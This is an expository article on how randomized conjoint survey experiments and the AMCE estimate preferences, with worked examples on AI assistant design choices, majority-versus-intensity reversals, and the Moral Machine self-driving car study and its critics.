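# What randomized conjoint experiments can and cannot tell us about public values for AI

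## How a conjoint experiment works and what it estimates

A conjoint experiment is a survey that describes options with randomly varied features and asks people to choose between them or rate them. Companies have used such surveys since the 1970s to work out which products to build. Political scientists use them to study how voters weigh candidates and policies, and some researchers now use them to find out how the public wants AI systems to behave and governments to regulate them.

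In a conjoint experiment, a respondent to an online survey might see two AI assistants side by side and be asked which she would rather use.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines | Refuses to answer | Answers |
| Confidence | Says how sure it is | Does not say how sure it is |
| Conversations | Keeps them | Deletes them |

She may like that B deletes her conversations but also want an assistant that says how sure it is. Neither assistant offers both, so she has to decide which matters more to her. The researcher can learn almost nothing from her one answer, because the assistants differ in all three respects and any of them could have decided her choice. The results come from thousands of such answers, with the features randomly recombined each time.

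### Profiles, levels and tasks

Each assistant in the table is called a profile. Its three features are called attributes, and each attribute here has two levels, such as refusing and answering, which makes eight possible assistants. In the simplest design, the software chooses the level of each attribute in each profile independently and with equal probability, so assistants that refuse delete conversations about as often as assistants that answer. Designers sometimes make some levels rarer or exclude combinations that make no sense.

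Real experiments are much larger. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, which set the framework for most later work, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) described hypothetical US presidential candidates by eight attributes, including age, religion, income and profession. The levels of these attributes allow 186,624 different candidates. The 311 respondents judged 3,466 profiles, so they saw less than 2% of the possible candidates. Such sparse coverage would ruin a comparison of particular candidates, but it does little harm to estimates of single attributes' effects.

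Each respondent usually completes several tasks, with new profiles every time. The candidate experiment used six pairs, and a companion experiment, in which respondents chose which of two immigrants to admit to the United States, used five. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues used fifteen in their handbook chapter *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2019). They report evidence that members of two online panels can complete as many as thirty before the quality of their answers detectably falls, but they warn against assuming the same of other samples. Researchers also shuffle the order of the attributes between respondents but keep it fixed for each person, so that nobody has to search the table afresh on every screen.

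A conjoint experiment can ask respondents to pick one profile, which is called a forced choice, or to rate each profile separately, often from one to seven. A forced choice resembles a vote and makes people weigh one feature against another, while a rating lets them mark both profiles as bad. Hainmueller and colleagues asked for both in the candidate experiment, and the results mostly agreed. The one notable exception was that candidates earning $5.1 million received slightly lower ratings than candidates earning $32,000 but won the head-to-head choices about as often. The two measures could differ more for AI assistants, because a person who would use neither assistant still has to pick one in a forced choice, and her pick counts as much as an enthusiast's.

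### The marginal mean and the AMCE

Suppose 100 respondents each complete ten tasks, choosing one of two profiles in each task. They see 2,000 profiles and choose 1,000. Suppose also that 1,000 of the profiles describe an AI that refuses questions about medicines and the other 1,000 describe one that answers them, and that respondents choose 540 profiles from the first group and 460 from the second.

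The marginal mean of a level is the share of profiles with that level that respondents choose, whatever the other features happen to be. Here it is 0.54 for refusing and 0.46 for answering. If $Y$ equals 1 for a chosen profile and 0 for a rejected one, and $A_j$ is the profile's level on attribute $j$, the marginal mean of level $\ell$ is

$$M_j(\ell) = E(Y \mid A_j = \ell).$$

In a forced choice between two profiles, 0.5 is the natural zero point, because respondents choose exactly half of everything they see.

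The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another. Hainmueller and colleagues introduced it. In the notation of Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, slightly simplified, the AMCE of level $\ell$ against reference level $\ell_0$ is

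$$\tau_{j\ell} = E\left(\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right).$$

$A_{-j}$ stands for all the profile's other attributes. $\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j})$ is the probability that respondents choose a profile with level $\ell$ and those other attributes, averaged over respondents and over the profiles it could be paired with. The outer expectation weights each combination of other attributes by how often the design produces it, so a different mix of profiles can change the AMCE.

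To apply this definition, we first fix everything except the assistant's behavior on medicines. For example, the assistant says how sure it is and keeps conversations, and its opponent has a particular set of features. We then take the probability that respondents choose the assistant when it refuses and subtract the probability that they choose it when it answers. We repeat this for every other combination of the fixed features and average the differences. There are 32 differences, because the assistant's other two attributes have four combinations and there are eight possible opponents.

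Nobody can carry this out directly, because each respondent would have to face the same pair twice with no memory of the first time. But because levels are assigned at random, refusing and answering profiles are alike on average in everything else, including their opponents, so the difference between the two marginal means estimates the AMCE. In the example, the estimate is 0.54 minus 0.46, or 8 percentage points. Most researchers estimate all of a study's AMCEs at once with a linear regression of the choices on indicators for the levels. When the design forbids some combinations of levels, they compute the difference within each permitted group and then take a weighted average.

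### What eight points means

The 0.54 is lower than the share of choices that go to the refusing assistant when the alternative answers, because the alternative is drawn at random and also refuses half the time. Of the 1,000 pairs, about 250 contain two refusing assistants. Respondents must choose one from each of those pairs, which accounts for 250 of the 540 refusing profiles they chose. The other 290 come from the roughly 500 pairs in which one assistant refuses and the other answers, and 290 out of 500 is 58%. When an attribute has two levels drawn independently and evenly, this head-to-head share is always 50% plus the AMCE. The AMCE of such an attribute therefore cannot exceed 50 points, so an effect of 8 should be judged against a maximum of 50, not 100. The 58% is a share of choices, and it need not match what a majority of people prefer.

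With three or more levels, the conversion no longer works. Suppose the medicines attribute has a third level, an assistant that answers and also refers the user to a pharmacist. Refusing still beats plain answering in 58% of direct comparisons, but the pharmacist version beats refusing in 80% and plain answering in 60%. If all three levels are equally common, the marginal mean is about 0.43 for refusing and 0.44 for plain answering. The AMCE of refusing against plain answering is then slightly negative, even though refusing wins most direct comparisons between the two.

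Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects to the AMCE on these grounds. He argues that it measures an effect on the chance of selection and generally mixes preferences with the composition of the field of competing profiles. He proposes a different quantity, the average component preference, built from the direct contests between levels. Of the 61 articles he reviewed from six political science journals, most studied preferences and nearly all reported AMCEs. Defenders of the AMCE have elections in mind. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* points out that the AMCE can be read plainly as a change in vote share in that setting, where how a candidate fares against the whole field is part of what the analyst wants to know. Ganter's objection has more force for a study of how an assistant should behave, and a researcher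 whose attributes have more than two levels would do well to report the direct contests too.

The AMCE is relative to a reference level, so it can also mislead when researchers compare groups of respondents. Suppose older and younger respondents both choose the pharmacist version 60% of the time, but older respondents choose plain answering 45% of the time and younger respondents 35%. Measured against plain answering, the pharmacist version has an AMCE of 15 points among older respondents and 25 among younger ones. The groups seem to disagree about pharmacists, but they differ only in how often they choose plain answering. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows this problem in published studies and recommends comparing marginal means instead.

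An AMCE near zero is just as easy to misread, because opposing effects can cancel. For example, stating how sure it is might make an assistant more attractive when it answers and less attractive when it refuses. Effects can also cancel across people if some like a feature and others dislike it. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) criticizes the common habit of taking a narrow interval around zero as proof that a feature does not matter, when it shows only that the average effect is weak.

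### Assumptions and how to check them

Estimating the AMCE by comparing marginal means requires three assumptions. First, what a respondent saw in other tasks must not affect her answer in the current one (no carryover). Second, whether a profile appears on the left or the right must not affect her answer. Third, the software must have assigned the levels at random, and every combination under study must have had some chance of appearing.

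Hainmueller and colleagues proposed a check for each assumption and applied the checks to their immigrant experiment. To check for carryover, they estimated the effects separately for each of the five tasks. In the pooled data, immigrants who needed an interpreter were 16 percentage points less likely to be chosen than those who spoke fluent English. In the separate tasks, this penalty ranged from 13 to 19 points, a spread well within chance. For position, they compared profiles shown first with profiles shown second and found penalties of 15 and 17 points. For randomization, they tested whether the immigrants' attributes predicted how ethnocentric the respondents who saw them were. The attributes did not, as expected under proper randomization. The researchers also checked whether an attribute's row in the table mattered, since tired respondents may read only the top. The interpreter penalty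 ranged from 10 to 23 points across rows, but the differences were not statistically significant.

That last range shows that these checks can miss large differences. With the data split nine ways, each part is so small that one estimate can be more than twice another without the two being statistically distinguishable. A researcher who finds carryover can use only each respondent's first task, but the estimates will be much less precise. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026), which covers a simpler kind of repeated design, recommends that researchers also report how much carryover their conclusions could withstand. No one has yet worked out the exact version of that calculation for conjoint experiments.

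The margin of error also has to account for dependence among the 2,000 profiles in the example. Choosing one profile in a pair means rejecting the other, and a respondent who dislikes refusals will tend to vote against them in every task. Researchers therefore cluster the standard errors by respondent, allowing any pattern of dependence among one person's answers and treating only different people's answers as independent. In a two-profile forced choice, the correction is often small. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) found that it raised standard errors by about 5%, compared with 78% when respondents ranked six profiles at a time. Without clustering, the 8-point effect has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 12 points.

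Clustering does not correct for careless answers. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and closely reproduced the published results, but found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random noise. This noise makes the estimates biased as well as less precise. If one answer in five were a coin toss, a true head-to-head share of 60% would be measured as 58%. They offer a statistical correction, but many published AMCEs predate it.

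### Why researchers use the design, and where it came from

The main advantage of a conjoint experiment is that it can separate the effects of many features that usually occur together. Hainmueller and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study of a news article about an immigrant, in which researchers changed the man's face, name and country of origin all at once. Any effect could have come from any of the three, or from what readers guessed about his education. The immigrant conjoint varied nine attributes at random and ruled out only a few implausible combinations, such as a doctor with no college education. Country of origin mattered little on average, and having no plans to look for work lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen more than any other single feature. All these effects are on one scale, so a researcher can compare them directly.

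Conjoint tasks also make people choose between features they want. If a survey asks separately whether an assistant should say how sure it is and whether it should delete conversations, respondents may say yes to both. In a conjoint task where each assistant does only one of these, they have to choose. Respondents may also answer more frankly on sensitive subjects, because the assistants differ in several features and they can attribute their choice to a less sensitive one.

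Statisticians value the average marginal component effect (AMCE) because estimating it requires few modeling assumptions. Older analyses in marketing and economics began from a theory of how consumers decide, and their estimates depended on that theory being right. The difference in means estimates the AMCE whether respondents add up pros and cons, look at a single feature or settle for the first tolerable option.

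The name comes from "conjoint measurement" in the mathematical psychology of the 1960s. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in 1971, because having customers judge cars and hotels on paper was far cheaper than building prototypes. Sociologists developed a similar tool in the same decade and called it the factorial survey. From the mid-1990s, economists of food, health and the environment took up discrete choice experiments, which are close relatives of the conjoint. Louviere, Flynn and Carson argue in the *Journal of Choice Modelling* that these have a different theoretical basis, and say that many studies labeled conjoint are really discrete choice experiments. Political scientists adopted the conjoint later, once online surveys had made fully randomized designs cheap to run, and by the spring of 2019 CBS News was showing a conjoint analysis of Democratic primary voters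 on television. Conjoint research has since come to involve AI in two ways. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) evaluates whether synthetic agents can replace human respondents. Other researchers keep the human respondents and make AI the subject, as in a conjoint experiment on moral consideration from the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) cites that experiment in presenting an open-source platform for conjoint surveys that use generative AI.

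## The five-voter election: why an average effect is not a majority preference

Respondents can be 8 points more likely on average to choose an assistant when it refuses questions about medicines, even if most of them don't want refusals, and a larger sample would not change this. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) uses an example with five voters to show that the AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference even when every respondent is perfectly rational.

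### Four candidates, five voters

The four candidates are a male Republican (MR), a female Republican (FR), a male Democrat (MD) and a female Democrat (FD). The voters rank them as follows.

| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MR | FD |
| 2 | FR | FR |
| 3 | MD | MD |
| 4 | FD | MR |

Three voters care mainly about party, and within each party they prefer the man. Two voters care mainly about sex and put both women first. So three of the five prefer a man to a woman of the same party. If each man runs against each woman, the votes are:

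| Contest | Votes for the man | Votes for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| MR against FR | 3 | 2 |
| MR against FD | 3 | 2 |
| MD against FD | 3 | 2 |
| MD against FR | 0 | 5 |

Men win three of the four contests by one vote each and lose the fourth unanimously, so they receive only 9 of the 20 votes.

The AMCE depends on how many votes candidates receive, not on how many contests they win. To compute it, we also need the two contests between candidates of the same sex, in which MR beats MD and FR beats FD, both by three votes to two. Each candidate has three contests and could win up to 15 votes. Out of a possible 30 votes for each sex, the men receive 14 and the women 16. The AMCE of being male is therefore −2/30, or about −6.7 percentage points. A researcher who took this for a majority preference would report that these voters prefer women.

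The average ranks explain the reversal. The three party voters place men one rank higher than women on average (2 against 3), and the two others place women two ranks higher than men (1.5 against 3.5). Summed across voters, women's advantage is four ranks and men's is three, so women have the better average rank, 2.4 against 2.6. Dividing that gap of 0.2 by three, the number of rivals each candidate faces, gives the AMCE of 1/15 in women's favor.

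Adding up ranks in this way is a voting method called the Borda count. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. Here FR wins with 10 points and MR comes second with 9, although MR would beat each of the other three in a direct contest. Abramson and colleagues proved that when all combinations of attributes are equally common, the AMCE is proportional to the difference in Borda scores between profiles with a feature and profiles without it. The AMCE therefore combines the direction of each person's preference with its intensity, meaning how far the feature moves a profile up or down that person's ranking.

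### The same reversal with AI assistants

Suppose five people choose among the three-attribute assistants from the previous section. Two of them prefer any assistant that refuses questions about medicines to any that answers them. The other three mildly prefer one that answers, but they first compare how the assistants handle confidence and conversations, and consider medicines only to break ties.

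The two people who insist on refusals always choose a refusing assistant over an answering one. When both assistants refuse, each assistant wins half the time on average. Since half of all opponents refuse, each of these people chooses a refusing assistant with probability 0.75 and an answering one with probability 0.25. Each person's individual effect is the difference, +0.5, which is the largest possible.

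For each of the other three, medicines matter only when the opponent has the same two other features, which happens in a quarter of pairs. Within that quarter, she chooses an answering assistant with probability 0.75 and a refusing one with probability 0.25, by the same reasoning as before. In the other three quarters medicines make no difference. Her individual effect is a quarter of −0.5, or −0.125. The AMCE of refusing is the average over all five people:

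$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times (-0.125)}{5} = \frac{0.625}{5} = 0.125.$$

Refusing raises an assistant's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, even though 60% of these people prefer answers. Reporting marginal means (0.56 for refusing and 0.44 for answering) would not reveal the majority's preference, because they average over the same people. A refusing assistant is chosen over an answering one 62.5% of the time when their other features are drawn at random, but 40% of the time when those features are identical.

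The size of the reversal depends on which other attributes are in the table. Suppose a researcher repeats the study with different numbers of two-level attributes, and the three people who mildly prefer answers care more about each added attribute than about medicines.

| Attributes in the study | Effect of refusing, two people | Effect of refusing, three people | AMCE of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
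| 1 (medicines only) | +50 points | −50 points | −10 points |
| 2 | +50 points | −25 points | +5 points |
| 3 | +50 points | −12.5 points | +12.5 points |
| 8 | +50 points | −0.4 points | +19.8 points |

Everyone's view on medicines stays the same throughout this table. The sign of the average effect changes because each new attribute gives the three people another reason to choose one assistant over another, so their view on medicines decides fewer of their choices.

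Abramson and colleagues also show how to bound the share of respondents who prefer a feature. In the three-attribute example, if each person's view on medicines does not depend on the other features, the strongest possible individual effect is 50 points and the weakest is 12.5. An AMCE of 12.5 points can arise when 40% of people favor refusals as strongly as possible and 60% oppose them as weakly as possible, or when everyone favors them as weakly as possible. It is therefore compatible with any share from 40% to 100%. An AMCE of 8 points, as in the previous section, is compatible with any share from about 33% to 93%. Only an AMCE above roughly 19 points would guarantee that a majority favors refusals, and with many attributes this threshold approaches 25 points, half of the maximum.

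### The defense: an election counts votes

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto accept all of this arithmetic and extend the Borda result to designs in which some profiles are more common than others, as long as the software draws the two profiles in a pair independently. But they argue that the majority preference on a single feature is usually the wrong thing to want to know about an election.

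They start by reading the AMCE as an effect on vote share. If the respondents are a random sample of the voters, and the profiles occur as often as such candidates do in the election of interest, the AMCE of being male is the difference between the expected vote share of a randomly drawn man and that of a randomly drawn woman, each facing an opponent drawn from the same field. This holds however voters form their preferences, whether or not attributes interact, and whatever rule turns votes into seats. In the five-voter example, women do receive more votes than men.

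They argue that such a measure should include intensity because real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. In their example, each voter prefers a candidate who shares her handedness, other things being equal. Since most voters are right-handed, a huge majority prefers right-handed candidates, perhaps a larger majority than for any policy. Yet almost nobody would let handedness decide her vote, so it would hardly affect any result. The AMCE would be close to zero, which is the right answer for someone trying to explain elections.

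They add that every average treatment effect has this property. If a drug saves a few lives and gives many people mild, temporary side effects, its average effect on long-term health can be positive even though most patients are slightly worse off. Few people would call that average misleading. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because health outcomes have the same scale for every patient, while intensity in a conjoint experiment is relative to the other attributes. A person who cares a little about medicines and nothing else in the table will choose by medicines every time, so her individual effect will be +50 or −50 points, the same size as that of someone who fears for her life.

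Bansak and his co-authors defend the AMCE, but they also list conclusions it does not support. They say that an AMCE of 5 points for older candidates, for example, does not show that most voters prefer older candidates, that supporters outnumber opponents by 5 points, or that being older raises a candidate's chance of winning by 5 points. In *Discussion*, a set of slides for a political methodology conference, Imai (2020) concluded that the two camps agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is useful for studying elections. He thinks researchers have to settle this separately for each application.

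The two sides also have different literatures in mind. Bansak and his co-authors reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% had vote shares or individual votes among their key outcomes. Ganter found no conjoint article in his review that was purely about the outcome of a selection process. Even in the candidate studies concerned with election results, researchers asked specific questions about what voters like.

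### Counting people instead of choices

Bansak and his co-authors found that counting how many respondents favor each level is essentially infeasible with conjoint data of typical size. The AMCE pools thousands of choices, but a count requires classifying each respondent separately, and each has made only a handful of relevant choices. Classifying people on so little evidence produces many mistakes, which do not cancel out.

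In the medicines example, suppose each person completes ten tasks, about five of which pit a refusing assistant against an answering one. Someone who mildly prefers answers will still pick the refusing assistant in 37.5% of those pairs, because its other features suit her better. She has about a 28% chance of picking it at least three times out of five, and a researcher who classifies people by their choices will then record her as favoring refusals. People who insist on refusals always pick the refusing assistant, so they are never misclassified. In a large population with the same mix of views, the researcher would find that 57% favor refusals, when the true share is 40%.

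It is easier to estimate a different quantity, the chance that a candidate with a given feature wins a majority against one without it. In the five-voter example, this chance is three in four, because the men win three of the four contests. Researchers still need a statistical model to estimate it, because most experiments collect too few answers per contest. With eight two-level attributes, there are 16,383 possible contests between a man and a woman, and 1,000 respondents completing 20 tasks each would supply little more than one answer per contest. Bansak and his co-authors obtained promising results in simulations, but they recommend other designs, such as asking directly, for estimating the share of people who prefer a feature.

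Ganter's average component preference, which uses only direct contests between levels, does not solve this problem either. It still averages choices, and Bansak and his co-authors point out that it also mixes direction with intensity. In the medicines example, it equals the AMCE of 12.5 points. Among the five voters, men take 45% of the votes in contests with women, so women also come out ahead on Ganter's measure. Estimating it requires enough pairs for every combination of two levels, and the software must randomize attributes independently or within known restrictions.

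Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten observe in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that the whole debate has been about averages, although many of its questions require individual-level data. Kirill Zhirkov had earlier shown how to get such data by fitting a separate regression to each respondent's answers. This requires a different kind of survey, in which respondents rate profiles on a numerical scale, each attribute has as few levels as possible (ideally two), and each person rates at least 20 profiles, preferably about 30.

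Zhirkov tried this in December 2019 with a simplified version of the experiment on admitting immigrants to the United States. He removed 74 people who gave every profile the same rating, leaving 929 who had each rated 30 immigrant profiles from 0 to 10. Depending on the attribute, between 25% and 40% of them reliably favored immigrants who had been to college, spoke good English or had never broken immigration rules. Almost nobody reliably favored the opposite. The averages therefore reflected the preferences of a minority that few others opposed, with no sign of a reversal like the one among the five voters.

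For most respondents, however, the individual estimates for these attributes were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhirkov interprets this as widespread indifference. Some of these respondents may be indifferent, but thirty ratings can easily be too few to detect a mild preference, and the average can miss a majority whose preferences are mild. The method works best for people with strong views, whose preferences are also the easiest to see in the AMCE.

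Another approach pools information from similar respondents. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) uses a neural network and traits such as age, party and education to predict how much each person values each level. Researchers can then use ordinary conjoint data to estimate the share of people who prefer a level, but this requires two substantial assumptions. Attributes must contribute separately to a profile's appeal, unless the researcher adds interactions by hand, and the method captures differences between people only as far as the measured traits predict them.

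They applied the method to an earlier experiment on candidates for public office, in which the average effect of a candidate's sex was close to zero. They estimated that 83% of respondents preferred women and described this as near-consensus hidden by the average. The *Example* chapter of their software's documentation analyzes the same experiment but reports that about 54% preferred women and 46% preferred men, which it describes as two opposing camps. The documentation uses nineteen respondent traits, while the April 2026 paper lists fifteen.

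An electorate in which nearly everyone prefers women is politically very different from one that is evenly split. The usual check cannot show which estimate is right, because both models reproduce the near-zero AMCE. Each respondent completed only three tasks, and the software's diagnostic, which its developers call experimental, rates that as too few to estimate how preferences are distributed. Hainmueller co-wrote both the defense of the AMCE and the new method. So far, this experiment supports the defense's warning about counting people.

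### Competing products and single rules

The vote-share reading also applies well to AI products that compete for users. A company deciding whether its assistant should refuse questions about medicines wants to know how many users it would gain or lose against rivals that differ in many other ways. In the three-attribute example, the company would gain users by refusing, because two people in five would choose a refusing assistant whatever else it did, and the other three would seldom reject one for refusing. Mild preferences rightly count for little here because they rarely change what people choose.

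This interpretation also suits regulatory proposals that compete as packages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country experiment, 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of such proposals. Its result for safety can be used to estimate how much a safety provision adds to a proposal's support against rival packages, but not how many people rank safety first.

The case is different when a developer has to set one rule for how an assistant treats all users' questions about medicines, while its handling of conversations and its statements of confidence stay as they are. The relevant comparison is between two assistants that differ only on medicines, and there answering wins by 60% to 40%. The 12.5-point effect in favor of refusing comes from comparisons in which the other features also vary, which they won't here. A researcher who had tested medicines alone would have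 found that refusing had an effect of −10 points. The additional attributes belong in the calculation for a market, where products really do differ on them, but for a single rule they let the researcher's choice of attributes determine whose opinion weighs most.

None of this makes 60% the right basis for the rule. *Balancing democracy* (Nitzan and Nitzan, 2024) treats respect for majorities and attention to intensity as separate principles, and a voting system can violate either one. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim had people combine the rankings of a group's members into a decision. Few followed majority rule, and many used rules that favor compromise. Developers face the same choice when they train language models on pooled human judgments, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports that the standard method is significantly biased when people's preferences differ.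 A developer who wants intensity to count could ask people which rule they prefer, then ask separately how much it would matter to them if the assistant followed the other one. Answers to the second question would also be hard to compare between people, but they would at least be about medicines and would not depend on how someone feels about deleted conversations.

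## The Moral Machine: forced choices about self-driving cars

The best-known conjoint experiment about AI is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Visitors tended to spare the young over the old, and executives over homeless people. Two psychologists later asked other people similar questions but also let them answer that the car should treat both groups equally. That was the most common answer to seven of their eight questions.

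### Thirteen crashes at a time

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site opened in June 2016 and later became available in ten languages. About 2.3 million volunteers in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on it.

Each crash appeared as two pictures. In one, the car stayed on course and was certain to kill one group; in the other, it swerved and was certain to kill the other group. Visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included babies in strollers, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

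Each session consisted of 13 crash scenarios. The software generated one entirely at random and used the other 12 to test six factors, twice each: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. To test age, it put up to five people on one side and matched each with an older person of the same sex on the other, so a boy and a woman might face a man and an elderly woman. To test number, it put the same characters on both sides, then added one to four more to one side.

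Three more factors varied at random in all twelve of these crashes: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million crashes were possible, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice. The designers ruled out some combinations, such as choices between two groups of passengers, which would have required a second car.

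### What an effect of 0.49 means

The researchers estimated an AMCE for each of the nine factors, counting a group as chosen when the visitor spared it. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine estimates. The last column of the table converts each one into a share of choices.

| Preference | AMCE | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
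| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

An AMCE converts to a head-to-head share differently here than it did for the AI assistants, where the share was 50% plus the AMCE. Two assistants could both refuse questions about medicines, but in the age crashes the software always set a younger group against an older one, as the supplement to the Moral Machine paper confirms. Every choice spared one group and killed the other, so the two groups' shares add up to 100%. An AMCE of 0.49 means the shares differ by 49 points, so they must be about 74.5% for the young and 25.5% for the old. The same conversion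 applies to the other eight factors, because the researchers estimated each effect only from crashes in which the two sides differed on that factor. An AMCE in this design can therefore reach 100 points, while for the assistants the maximum was 50. If the age of each group had been drawn independently, as the assistants' features were, an AMCE of 0.49 would have meant that visitors spared the young in 99% of the crashes where the groups differed in age.

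The choice of design can even change which preferences look strongest when people's opinions stay the same. The team later added a small number of crashes between two similar groups, such as men against men, and left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving such crashes equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. The effect of number would not change, because crashes that test it always have to set a larger group against a smaller one. Sparing the young would then have an AMCE of about 0.25, compared with 0.51 for sparing more lives, although the two are almost equal in the published results.

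The 74.5% is again a share of choices, not of people, and some of the remaining choices may be mistakes. The effects were larger among visitors who opened the written description of a crash, which suggests that others misread the drawings.

Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters, using crashes with a single character on one side. Visitors were most inclined to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Criminals ranked near the bottom, between dogs and cats. The researchers called the three strongest preferences, for sparing humans, more lives and the young, possible building blocks for machine ethics, though they did not want policymakers to adopt such rankings wholesale. They also warned that a government that gave children no special status would face a backlash when a car killed one.

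### "Treat equally" as a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that people who had to choose between killing men and killing women could not express a preference for equality. Their first study used American and British samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons remained.

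They asked eight separate questions, one for each Moral Machine factor except species. Respondents in the forced-choice group, for example, had to say whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or the reverse. A second group, chosen at random, saw the same questions with a third answer, which in this example was to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

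| Question | Forced choice | With a third answer | Treat equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save women rather than men | 87.7% | 2.1% at most | 97.9% |
| Save children rather than the elderly | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Save more people rather than fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% |

Bigman and Gray point out that their forced-choice group reproduced the pattern of the Moral Machine. The preferences match in direction but differ greatly in size. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women in about 56% of choices, while 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's respondents did so. This is probably because a mild preference decides fewer choices when other features also vary, as in the medicines example, and Bigman and Gray's question varied only gender. Almost all of the 87.7% majority disappeared when respondents could decline to take gender into account, so it is weak evidence of a strong public demand to spare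 women.

In the first study, "treat equally" was the only answer that did not mention killing, so some respondents may have imagined that nobody would die. In a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, Bigman and Gray reworded this answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

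On other questions, the new wording changed the answers a lot. According to Paulo and colleagues, support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, and 38.8% now wanted to save the young. Support for ignoring the number of victims fell from 39.7% to 17.9%. A narrow majority of 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law. Part of the change may come from the sample, because the second study used a convenience panel.

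In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two kinds of car should be allowed on the road. One would go only by features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car had to swerve. The other would also go by personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This is strong evidence against the second car, but the question was also a forced choice that bundled age with gender and status. Respondents who wanted cars to save children but objected to ranking people by status had no option that matched both views. Almost four in ten respondents in the second study wanted to save the young, but only one in ten in the third chose the car that would do so.

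### The reply and the sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), agreed that how researchers measure preferences can affect what they find, but denied that the Moral Machine had forced anyone to discriminate. Every crash varied at least two factors, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and, for example, always kept the car on course. If millions had ignored age, they argued, its AMCE would have been close to zero.

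Bigman and Gray's second study allows a rough test of this argument. Because the software assigns the other features at random, a visitor who ignores gender will spare men and women equally often over many crashes, and so adds nothing to the AMCE for gender. A visitor who always spares women adds the maximum. The AMCE therefore cannot be larger than the share of people who want gender to count, provided that everyone else ignores it.

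| Feature | Wanted it to count (second study) | Moral Machine AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.4% | 12 points |
| Fitness | 11.2% | 16 points |
| Status | 15.3% | 35 points |
| Age | 38.9% | 49 points |

All four effects exceed this limit. Either the Moral Machine's visitors held different views from an American online panel, which is quite possible, or many of them used features that they would have told a pollster to ignore. For gender and fitness, the excess is about 5 points and could easily reflect the difference in samples. For status, it is 20 points, which is harder to explain that way.

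In their reply, Awad and colleagues also objected that the third answer, "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", has only pleasant connotations, though it could be described just as accurately as letting the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. They noted that the more neutral wording in the second study had reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. They added that people who can openly endorse equality may do so partly because it sounds good.

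The Moral Machine researchers then reported data they had left out of the original paper. After visitors had judged 13 crashes, the site asked whether they wanted to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor could put it in the middle to show that age should not matter. In total, 585,531 users moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

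On the sliders, users still clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, they most often chose the middle, which fits the small AMCEs for those factors. They also most often chose to treat executives and homeless people equally, although visitors had favored executives by 35 points in the crash scenarios. Awad and colleagues took this difference as a sign of an implicit bias that users would probably not want cars to act on.

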